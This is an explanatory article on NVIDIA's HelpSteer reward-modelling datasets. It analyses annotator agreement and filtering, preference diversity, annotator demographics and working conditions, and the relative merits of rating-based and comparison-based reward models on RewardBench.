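If each annotator tossed a coin to choose between two scores four points apart, the HelpSteer2 procedure would keep the first three ratings when they matched. Otherwise, two more annotators would toss coins, and the procedure would keep the three closest ratings. Any five tosses include at least three that match, so the three ratings kept would always be identical. Their kappa would be exactly 1, although they would contain no information about the answers.

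The limit on spread has a similar effect. If three annotators each pick a whole number from 0 to 4 at random, 65 of the 125 equally likely combinations have a spread of at most two points. Among those, the mean squared difference between two annotators is 1.54, while the value expected by chance is 3.08. Discarding the other 60 combinations therefore raises kappa from 0 to 0.5.

The unfiltered kappas of 0.465 and 0.489 show that HelpSteer's annotators agreed far above chance. But the rise from 0.489 to 0.843 in HelpSteer2-Preference came entirely from processing after the annotators had finished. A filtered kappa measures how consistent the remaining labels are with one another, so the unfiltered value is a better guide to whether two new annotators would agree about a new answer.

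The filter can also change a label. If five people rate an answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, their average is 2.8, which rounds to 3. The three closest ratings, 3, 4 and 4, have an average of 3.67, which rounds to 4.

Averaging everyone's ratings would also reduce noise. If annotators make independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ ratings as $n\kappa/(1+(n-1)\kappa)$. Reliability here means how well the average would match that of another group of the same size. With $\kappa = 0.465$, it is 0.72 for three annotators and 0.81 for five. But averaging can't correct the ratings of someone who misread the task or didn't try, so there is a good argument for removing those.

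### Noise or differing tastes?

The case for filtering is that a reward model can't learn what makes an answer good from contradictory labels. With enough data, random errors cancel out, but HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 prompts, so each wrong label matters more. Wang and colleagues inspected early annotations for the HelpSteer3 feedback data and found that outliers tended to be mistaken. Their example is an annotator who rates an answer slightly helpful when four others rate it perfectly helpful.

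The argument against this filter is that annotators also disagree because they want different things. The HelpSteer2 team acknowledged this and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between reducing noise and keeping data. But the filter doesn't distinguish between an annotator who overlooked a mistake and one who prefers shorter answers.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), three of them from the HelpSteer team, tested how much of the disagreement was a matter of taste. They used the individual HelpSteer2 annotations for about 12,000 pairs, including pairs left out of the original release. Each pair had three to five annotators. They inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between that person's two helpfulness scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

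A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The disagreement was substantial in 15% of all pairs, where each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.389. In MultiPref, another dataset, 39% of pairs diverged and kappa was 0.268, so HelpSteer2's annotators agreed more even before filtering.

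Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause of disagreement | Share of diverging HelpSteer2 pairs |
|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
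| Technical level | 10% |

One ambiguous prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model introduces itself as a server and lists its strengths. In the other, it displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both interpretations are valid, and the choice between them depends on what the user wanted.

The result on length also makes it harder to interpret the earlier finding that helpfulness in HelpSteer2 has almost no correlation with length (0.08). Annotators may not have cared about length, or some may have liked long answers and others short ones, so their preferences cancelled out.

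The study concludes that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Its evidence is suggestive but limited, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators, and a difference in formatting doesn't prove that formatting decided anyone's choice. The team developed its categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 and agreed moderately on the full set of causes, with a kappa of 0.58. Errors also played a part in about a quarter of the cases, so the HelpSteer team's view of outliers may be partly right. The two findings are compatible, since one annotator who disagrees with four others is probably mistaken more often than two who disagree with three. However, keeping only the closest three ratings excludes the minority in both situations.

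Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among annotators. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between the scores of the two answers in each pair. For a regression reward model trained on combined labels, the average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them saw a tie, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they were substantially split. The paper describes this as failing to distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. That is slightly too harsh, since 1.22 is about halfway between the gaps for ties and agreement. But if a reward model clearly favors one answer when people are deeply split, an assistant trained with it will serve only some of them.

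Training on every individual annotation instead of the combined labels did not solve the problem. The researchers had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range means annotators are likely to disagree. This model was better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a random pair from the first group a higher disagreement score than a random pair from the second, and 0.5 is chance.

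HelpSteer3 came out after this study and still used the consensus filter. Wang and colleagues said they dropped pairs with large disagreements because the task was too subjective or an annotator had missed something important. The first reason implies, as the critics had argued, that some of the discarded disagreement was genuine. A reward model that gives each answer a single score couldn't have represented that disagreement anyway, so the filter is defensible for training that kind of model. But the filtered data is a poor basis for studying how people differ, and the individual annotations that Zhang and colleagues released are more useful for that.

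### Who the annotators were

The first two datasets reflect only the judgements of people in the United States. The HelpSteer2 paper warns that this may make the data less useful for audiences elsewhere. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept Scale AI for tasks in English and hired a second company, Translated, for the other languages. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science, engineering and mathematics tasks, work experience in software engineering for code tasks, and fluency in the relevant language for the language tasks. They could use a search engine to check facts but could not use language models.

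HelpSteer3's annotators came from about 80 countries and regions, but the general tasks were less international than that suggests.

| Preference tasks | Largest shares of annotators by location |
|---|---|
| General | US 57.3%, UK 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | US 58.9%, UK 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Languages other than English | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

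About 85% of the annotators for general tasks were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Most of the geographical variety comes from the code tasks, where culture presumably matters less, and from the tasks in other languages.

The two companies' annotators also used the preference scale differently. In the Scale AI subsets, judgements clustered around −2 and 2, while Translated's annotators more often rated one answer only slightly better than the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection. Neither explanation fits all the data on its own, because the code prompts also came from ShareGPT but still produced strong judgements, and Scale AI's annotators had mostly given mild ones in HelpSteer2-Preference.

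This difference in habits also affects kappa. The multilingual subset has the lowest value, 0.857, compared with 0.894 to 0.897 for the other three. But its scores vary less, and by the same rough calculation as for coherence, its annotators' scores were about as far apart as those for the general tasks.

Location data for online workers may not be fully reliable. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement showed the dashboard of an account on Outlier, which Scale AI owns. A buyer would appear to be in a country where they don't live. There is no evidence that this happened in HelpSteer, but the risk applies to any dataset that relies on remote contractors.

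### Pay and working conditions

The HelpSteer papers include the vendors' own accounts of how they treat annotators. Scale AI says that it pays fairly and competitively, guided by standards that include the Anker methodology, a way of estimating living wages. It sets rates according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and lists them on its platform. Workers can use round-the-clock support, moderated discussion channels and a hotline for anonymous complaints, and specialists review pay disputes. The account gives no rates, so readers can't check whether the pay was fair.

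Translated commits more specifically to ensuring that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. It also says it limits new sign-ups and matches people with jobs to reduce the unpaid time they spend looking for work. Annotators can appeal bad reviews and disciplinary decisions, and their contracts don't require them to waive their right to take legal action.

AlgorithmWatch's independent report *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes accusations of exploitation, underpayment and wage theft against companies that manage this kind of work. It follows a man in Brighton who saw an Outlier advertisement in December 2024, when he needed extra money before starting a PhD in literature.

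In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over Outlier, a platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replay of an entire work session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, and the complaints describe these checks as invasive and repeated without explanation. noyb also alleges that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on the platform during work (Rijo, *Scale AI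 faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026).

Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) noted in early November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

These reports are about Outlier in general, not the HelpSteer projects. The HelpSteer2 paper says the support team of Remotasks, a different Scale AI platform, handled workers' complaints. The reports therefore don't show what HelpSteer annotators earned or how closely Scale AI monitored them, but they are a reason not to rely on the vendor's description alone.

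## Ratings versus pairwise comparisons

An annotator can rate each answer on a scale or say which of two answers is better. Developers have disagreed about which method produces better reward models, partly because no public dataset had both ratings and comparisons of the same answers that were collected for training such models. HelpSteer2-Preference provided this data in October 2024. In NVIDIA's tests, the two methods worked about equally well, and a model trained on ratings and then on comparisons did slightly better than models trained on only one of them.

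### The case for each

Ratings take less work when a prompt has many answers. Ten answers need ten ratings but form 45 pairs, and in general $n$ answers form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The saving is smaller in practice because annotators don't have to compare every pair. Nine comparisons are enough to connect ten answers, although each mistake then affects the results more.

A helpfulness rating of 4 also means the same whether the user wanted a poem or a tax calculation, so a developer can keep every answer rated 3 or above from thousands of prompts. A preference shows only that an annotator judged one answer better than another, and both may be poor.

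The main argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict annotator would give two answers a 2 and a 3, and a lenient one would give them a 3 and a 4. They agree on which answer is better and by how much. But if the lenient annotator rates only the worse answer and the strict one rates only the better, both answers get a 3. A comparison avoids this because one person judges both. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, say that earlier alignment research avoided numerical ratings out of concern that they would be noisy, poorly calibrated and mentally demanding. Two influential 2022 projects, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, both trained reward models on comparisons.

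A five-point scale is also coarse. Two answers can both deserve a 3 even though most people would rather have one than the other.

Both sides of this argument are weaker for HelpSteer2. With only two answers per prompt, ratings don't save work, since two ratings replace a single comparison. The same person also rates both answers, which makes the ratings partly comparative. In the example above, the strict and the lenient annotator would each have rated both answers, and the one-point gap would have remained. Their different standards would still affect comparisons between prompts, though averaging three people's ratings reduces the effect.

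*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share was 0.26 in the first HelpSteer and close to zero in HelpSteer2, so in the newer dataset the rating of one answer is almost no help in predicting the rating of the other. Rating the two answers together may have encouraged annotators to push the scores apart, but the wider mix of models behind HelpSteer2's answers could also explain the change.

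### What HelpSteer2-Preference recorded

After rating both answers, annotators chose one of seven options. Six were for marking either answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The seventh was that neither answer is valid, for cases in which picking a winner would be pointless. In the guidelines' example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but both are wrong because it is early the next morning in Singapore. The team left out an "equally good" option because it wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

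The guidelines match each preference strength to a kind of difference between the answers. "Slightly better" is for answers that follow the instructions equally well, are equally correct, and differ only in style or clarity. "Much better" applies when, for example, one answer is correct and the other isn't. Annotators who could find no difference were supposed to prefer the shorter answer.

Filtering left 7,118 pairs, with 6,766 for training and the rest for validation. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the preference labels and the difference in the two helpfulness ratings. That is high, but the same people gave both judgements within minutes of each other. As a rough comparison from another field, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores for a set of texts and scores derived from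 human pairwise comparisons.

When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that comparisons can separate answers that a five-point scale cannot. Some of this 45.5% is probably an artefact. Averages of 2.67 and 3.33 both round to 3, so some of the "equal" ratings may not have been equal before rounding. Annotators also had to choose one answer. If three annotators saw no difference and chose at random, all three would pick the same answer a quarter of the time, which would look like a consistent preference. The rule about choosing the shorter answer would create more such cases.

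Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The order of presentation may have influenced them, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The comparison format does not seem to be the cause, because the second answer also received the higher helpfulness rating more often, in 39.3% of pairs compared with 33.9% for the first.

### Learning from ratings

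A regression reward model works from the language model's activations at the last token of an answer, a long list of numbers $h$ that can draw on the whole text. A linear layer turns this list into five predicted ratings:

$$\hat{s}_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 5.$$

Each rating is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant. Training adjusts these weights and the language model itself to reduce the squared error,

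$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2,$$

where $s_k$ is the human rating. Missing a rating by two points costs four times as much as missing it by one. Since the human ratings run from 0 to 4, the predictions usually do too.

Choosing between answers requires a single number. To pick training examples for assistants, Wang and colleagues left out complexity and verbosity and kept the other three of the weights they had tuned on RewardBench:

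$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

The table applies this to the two invented answers about boiling an egg and to two further invented cases.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg answer A, short and right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.60 |
| Egg answer B, technical and wrong about the time | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
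| Complete and accurate, but confusing in places | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6.70 |
| Clear, but with a small omission | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6.15 |

The egg answers tied when all five ratings counted equally, but the weighted sum separates them easily. The ranking of the last two rows is more debatable. Helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together, and losing a point on both lowers an answer's score by 1.45, compared with 0.45 for a point of coherence. The formula therefore ranks the confusing answer higher, which may be the wrong choice for a beginner. A model trained on helpfulness alone has only one output, so it needs no weighting.

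### Learning from comparisons

A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same structure with a single output, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The underlying statistical model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives each competitor a hidden strength $p > 0$ and treats the observed preferences as noisy reflections of it. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^r$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Training makes the human choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

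$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. If the two scores are equal, the model gives the chosen answer a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 1 in the right direction corresponds to 73% and a loss of 0.31. With a gap of 3 in the wrong direction, the model gives the human choice a probability of only 5%, and the loss is 3.05.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a number $f(x)$ to every score, and this number depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The new difference is

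$$\big[r(x,y_c)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_r)+f(x)\big] = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r),$$

so the loss is exactly the same. Training can't tell the two sets of scores apart, even if $f(x)$ is 5 for a question about eggs and −20 for one about tax. A score of 4 on one prompt may therefore belong to a worse answer than a score of 2 on another. The best model from HelpSteer2-Preference gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer can use such a model to pick the best of ten drafts, but has no good reason to keep every answer above −10.

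Squared error does constrain the level of the scores. If a regression model makes errors of $e_1$ and $e_2$ on two answers to one prompt, its average squared error is

$$\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} = \left(\frac{e_1-e_2}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first term on the right is small when the model correctly predicts the gap between the two answers' ratings, and the second is small when it correctly predicts their average. Bradley–Terry training also teaches the model about the gap, but it has no term for the average.

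Comparing answers to different prompts would fill this gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers to share a prompt. It also shows that, under simple assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which should make them easier to tell apart. HelpSteer has no such comparisons, and annotators might struggle to say whether a decent poem is better than a slightly wrong recipe.

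### Using the strength of a preference

The regular Bradley–Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" identically. There are two simple ways to include the strength $m$, which HelpSteer2-Preference records as 1, 2 or 3. Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a margin from the gap, and Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss that multiplies the whole expression. With $\Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$, the three losses are

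$$L_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

Suppose annotators judged one answer much better than the other ($m = 3$) and the model scores it 1 point higher. The regular loss is $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.31$, the margin loss is $-\log\sigma(-2) = 2.13$, and the scaled loss is $3 \times 0.31 = 0.94$.

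The regular loss trains the model only to put the two responses in the right order, with as much confidence as the data supports. The margin loss pushes the gap between their scores to roughly 3 or more, and heavily penalizes a gap of 1 even though the order is right. The scaled loss sets no target for the gap, but counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a slight one, as if the pair appeared three times in the data.

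The next table shows the losses for other predictions when the preference is strong. The number in brackets is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly training widens the gap.

| Predicted gap | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.94 (2.19) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

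A high margin loss on a correct prediction drives the model further in the right direction on that pair, not away from it as Wang and colleagues worry, although the larger update could disturb its predictions elsewhere. The margin and scaled losses differ more clearly in their slopes. The margin loss's slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so it is almost the same for a bad mistake on a strong preference as for a moderate one, and it stays substantial on pairs that the model already gets right. The scaled loss's slope is almost three times as steep for the bad mistake and soon flattens on correct pairs.

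The team also expected the scaled loss to be less affected by labelling errors. Annotators are more likely to prefer the worse response when the two are close in quality, and the loss gives those pairs the least weight.

### The matched comparison on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained all their models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, using ratings or preferences for the same prompts and answers. These are the RewardBench scores as of October 2024.

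| Reward model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | All five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression | Helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | Regular loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry | Margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry | Scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, started from the helpfulness regression model | Regular loss | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, started from the helpfulness regression model | Margin loss | 93.0 |
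| Bradley–Terry, started from the helpfulness regression model | Scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, started from the helpfulness regression model | Scaled loss and weight extrapolation | 94.1 |

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. With 2,985 tasks and about 93% of them correct, a score has a standard error of roughly half a point. Models tested on the same tasks tend to fail on the same ones, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than this error suggests. But for each setup, the team tried three learning rates, tested several saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score.

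The gap of 0.3 between the best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch therefore doesn't favour either method, as the paper also concludes. The gap of 0.6 between five attributes and helpfulness alone is also inconclusive. But the five-attribute model scored lower even though the team chose its weights by searching about four million combinations for the best RewardBench result, so there is no sign on this test that the other four attributes helped the model rank answers.

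The evidence for the scaled loss is stronger. The scaled loss beat the regular loss by 1.2 points in training from scratch and by 1.0 when both started from the regression model. The margin loss used the same strength labels but gave no improvement over the regular loss in training from scratch, so how a loss uses the labels seems to matter as well as the information in them.

Combining the two kinds of label raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7. Extra training alone does not seem to explain the gain, because the score was only 92.9 when the team converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage. The separately collected preferences apparently contained information that the ratings lacked. The order of the stages also matters, since regression training that started from a Bradley–Terry model reached only 92.2. The team attributes this to the starting model's scores,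 which range from about −35 to 5, so the model must first learn to predict values from 0 to 4.

Weight extrapolation produced the final 0.4 points. It extends the second stage's change to the model's weights further in the same direction, without more training. The team tried ten factors from 1.1 to 2.0, then 19 more at intervals of 0.01, and settled on 1.52. A search that fine can find a small gain by luck. In another check, the team removed some prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and retrained the 93.7 model. The score fell to 93.3, which the paper describes as not very different, so by that standard the 0.4-point gain from extrapolation isn't much of a difference either.

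The two kinds of model also received different amounts of training. The regression models made two passes over about 20,000 rated answers, including answers from pairs that were excluded from the preference data as ties. The Bradley–Terry models made only one pass over 6,766 pairs, because further passes caused overfitting, and used a third of the computing time. They came close to the regression models despite less training, which is a point in their favour.

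### Models trained to explain their choice

Annotators had also written reasons for their preferences, usually about four sentences long. Wang and colleagues trained models to read both answers, write a comparison in the same style and finish with a verdict. The full version scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 84.0 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as a judge without this training, but it was still well below the models that output a score.

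Training on up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, and adding copies of each pair in reverse order raised it from 86.8 to 88.1. But the best version, which scored 90.0, was trained to give only the verdict, so the human explanations seem to have lowered the score. The team suggests that a model can work out its own reasons for preferring an answer, in a form more useful to it than the written ones. Choosing between two answers may also be harder than scoring one, because the model must judge both and then compare them.

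These results come from a small set of loosely structured explanations, and about half of the opening statements didn't include the word "because". The results also apply only to models that learn by imitating human text. In 2025, Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train generative reward models on the HelpSteer3 preferences. Their attempt to start from an ordinary Llama model failed, and they concluded that the method needs a model that already reasons before it answers. They kept the scaled Bradley–Terry loss for their conventional reward models.

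### Later tests with smaller models

NVIDIA's comparison used a single 70-billion-parameter model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated it with 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters. They trained each model once on the HelpSteer2 ratings and once on the preferences. Regression on the ratings did better in all but three cases, often by a wide margin.

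| Starting model | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Phi-3 small | 72.4 | 74.1 |

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that regression depends less on the quality of the starting model, and that the gap may close at 70 billion parameters. They name Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B as strong models with a much smaller gap, but the gap is still about 16 points for Gemma and about 10 for Qwen. For Falcon3 10B, it is 28 points.

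Poor training probably explains much of the difference. The Bradley–Terry version of Falcon3 10B scored only 53.1% on ordinary chat, the easiest category, where guessing would give 50%. A capable model trained on thousands of human preferences should do far better, and Ahrabian and colleagues report more instability and overfitting with this method. They also used the regular loss, which doesn't account for the strength of each preference.

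Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, got much better results from the same kind of label. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the HelpSteer2 preferences and reached 80.2 with the margin loss, compared with 68.7 in the earlier study. Their new loss reached 84.3, slightly above the earlier regression result. Because the two studies used different training settings, this doesn't show that comparisons are better than ratings, only that differences in training can produce a large gap between two methods.

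The new loss uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical technique. It places the score gap $\Delta$ on a line divided by thresholds into one section for each label from −3 to 3. If $\zeta_k$ is the upper boundary of the section for label $k$, the probability of that label or a lower one is $\sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$. The model learns the thresholds along with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how large a gap counts as "much better". The most successful version uses thresholds that are symmetric around zero.

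Afsharrad and colleagues compared this with the margin and scaled losses, and with a soft-label loss that treats a strong preference as, for example, a 95% chance that the preferred answer is better, and a slight preference as a lower chance. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 separately. The averages below cover all six combinations.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
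|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal, same thresholds in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |

The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations on RewardBench but in only two on RM-Bench. NVIDIA's evidence for the scaled loss came entirely from RewardBench, so its advantage may not carry over to other tests. The ordinal loss had the best average on both benchmarks, although it came first in only seven of the 12 individual results.

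The ordinal model had difficulty predicting the exact strength of a preference. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it got the label exactly right 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. But the exact labels may not matter much for ranking. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the training labels by one level in some or all of the pairs, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6. The thresholds can adjust to a consistent shift, so this method should also tolerate annotators who are all a little too generous or too harsh with their preferences.

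### Comparing scores across prompts

RewardBench and RM-Bench always compare answers to the same prompt, so they can't test whether scores are comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed a test for this. A reward model scores a large pool of answers to many prompts, and the test averages the human ratings of the top-scoring 30%.

The first experiment used small Qwen3 models trained on the original HelpSteer, which has four answers per prompt. One version learned both the average rating of the four answers and the differences between their ratings. Another learned only the differences, which, as in Bradley–Terry training, doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version that learned the averages selected answers with human ratings 0.12 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale. The other version ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better,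 with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. A developer who chose between them using a benchmark like RewardBench would therefore pick the model that is worse for filtering data.

In a similar experiment with HelpSteer2 pairs, the version that learned the averages selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley–Terry model selected. This is a little surprising because HelpSteer2 has almost no variation between prompts to learn from. The same version was also better at ranking answers within a prompt than the version that learned only differences (68.1% against 65.0%), so some of its advantage may come from better training.

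Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful across prompts in practice, although the mathematics doesn't require them to be. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. For each prompt, they had other models write reference answers and subtracted the average score of those answers from every score. This can't change the order of answers to the same prompt. If the level of the scores were arbitrary, removing it should not have harmed the selection.

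Instead, all six models selected worse answers, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the models trained on comparisons and 0.07 to 0.15 for those trained on ratings. The comparison-trained models had evidently learned something about absolute quality, although their training loss didn't require it. A likely reason is that a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so features that mark a bad answer to one question also lower the scores of bad answers to others. Without the subtraction, the answers selected by the rating-trained models had an average rating of about 3.3, and those selected by the comparison-trained models averaged 3.2 to 3.3, compared with 2.83 for random selection.

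Even a well-calibrated rating leaves out how much an answer matters. Whitfill and Slocum describe a choice between an assistant that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that improves the wording on two prompts. The second assistant wins more comparisons, although most people would want the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can reliably find the preferred assistant from such win-or-lose comparisons alone, because the data doesn't show how to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another.

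Their solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and annotators reported that giving an amount took only 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer annotators chose. The first model had an advantage because it was tested on the kind of label it had learned from, but the result shows that the amounts aren't just noise.

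Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinary rating scales don't solve the problem, because their steps have no fixed value. HelpSteer's helpfulness scale measures how well an answer met the request, so a drop from 4 to 2 counts the same for an answer about a medicine dose as for a limerick. The preference strengths have the same limitation. A developer who wants an assistant to be more careful about the dose would have to give that prompt extra weight in training.

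## Strong reward models from small datasets

In June 2024, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 took first place on RewardBench with a score of 92.0. Wang and colleagues built it by training Nemotron-4 340B, an NVIDIA language model with 340 billion parameters, on only about 10,000 prompts with two rated answers each. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has roughly ten times as many comparisons.

The lead was narrow and partly due to the model's size. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with GPT-4-generated data, scored 90.8. Meta's much larger Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 when the team trained it on HelpSteer2.

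The 92.0 also leaves out an optional part of RewardBench made up of older preference datasets. NVIDIA's model scored 67.4 there, against 74.3 for ArmoRM and 78.2 for a model from the company Cohere. If this part had counted as much as each of the four main categories, NVIDIA's model would have lost first place, with 87.1 against 87.5 for ArmoRM and 87.3 for Cohere's model. Wang and colleagues report it separately and suggest that rival models had trained on other portions of the same datasets, which is a reasonable objection to including it.

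### One model, four datasets

Wang and colleagues compared four openly licensed datasets more fairly by training the same model, Llama 3 70B, on each. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
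| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

Training on HelpSteer2 gave no advantage on ordinary chat, but the resulting model beat the one trained on Open Assistant on hard chat and safety. About four-fifths of its lead over the model trained on the first HelpSteer came from safety and reasoning, where the earlier model did little better than guessing. Llama 3 70B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the model, scored 76.0 as a judge without any reward training, higher than two of the four trained reward models.

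Wang and colleagues attribute HelpSteer2's success to the quality of its data and to its five attributes, which they say give a reward model more information than a simple preference. But the first HelpSteer has the same five attributes and many more rated answers, and it came last. So neither the attributes alone nor the amount of data can explain HelpSteer2's success.

### What changed between the two releases

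HelpSteer2's labels were more reliable than HelpSteer's because they combined several people's ratings of each answer. This probably helped, but noisy labels alone probably don't explain the HelpSteer model's near-chance results on safety and reasoning. The same model scored 93.3 on ordinary chat, so it had learned something from its labels.

The answers also became better and more varied. A single model wrote the answers in the original HelpSteer, while three generations of NVIDIA models wrote about 86% of those in HelpSteer2, the outside model Mixtral 8x7B wrote 7.9%, and people wrote 5.9%. RewardBench's hard chat category tests whether a reward model can distinguish an excellent answer from a good one, and a single mediocre model can provide few examples of that difference.

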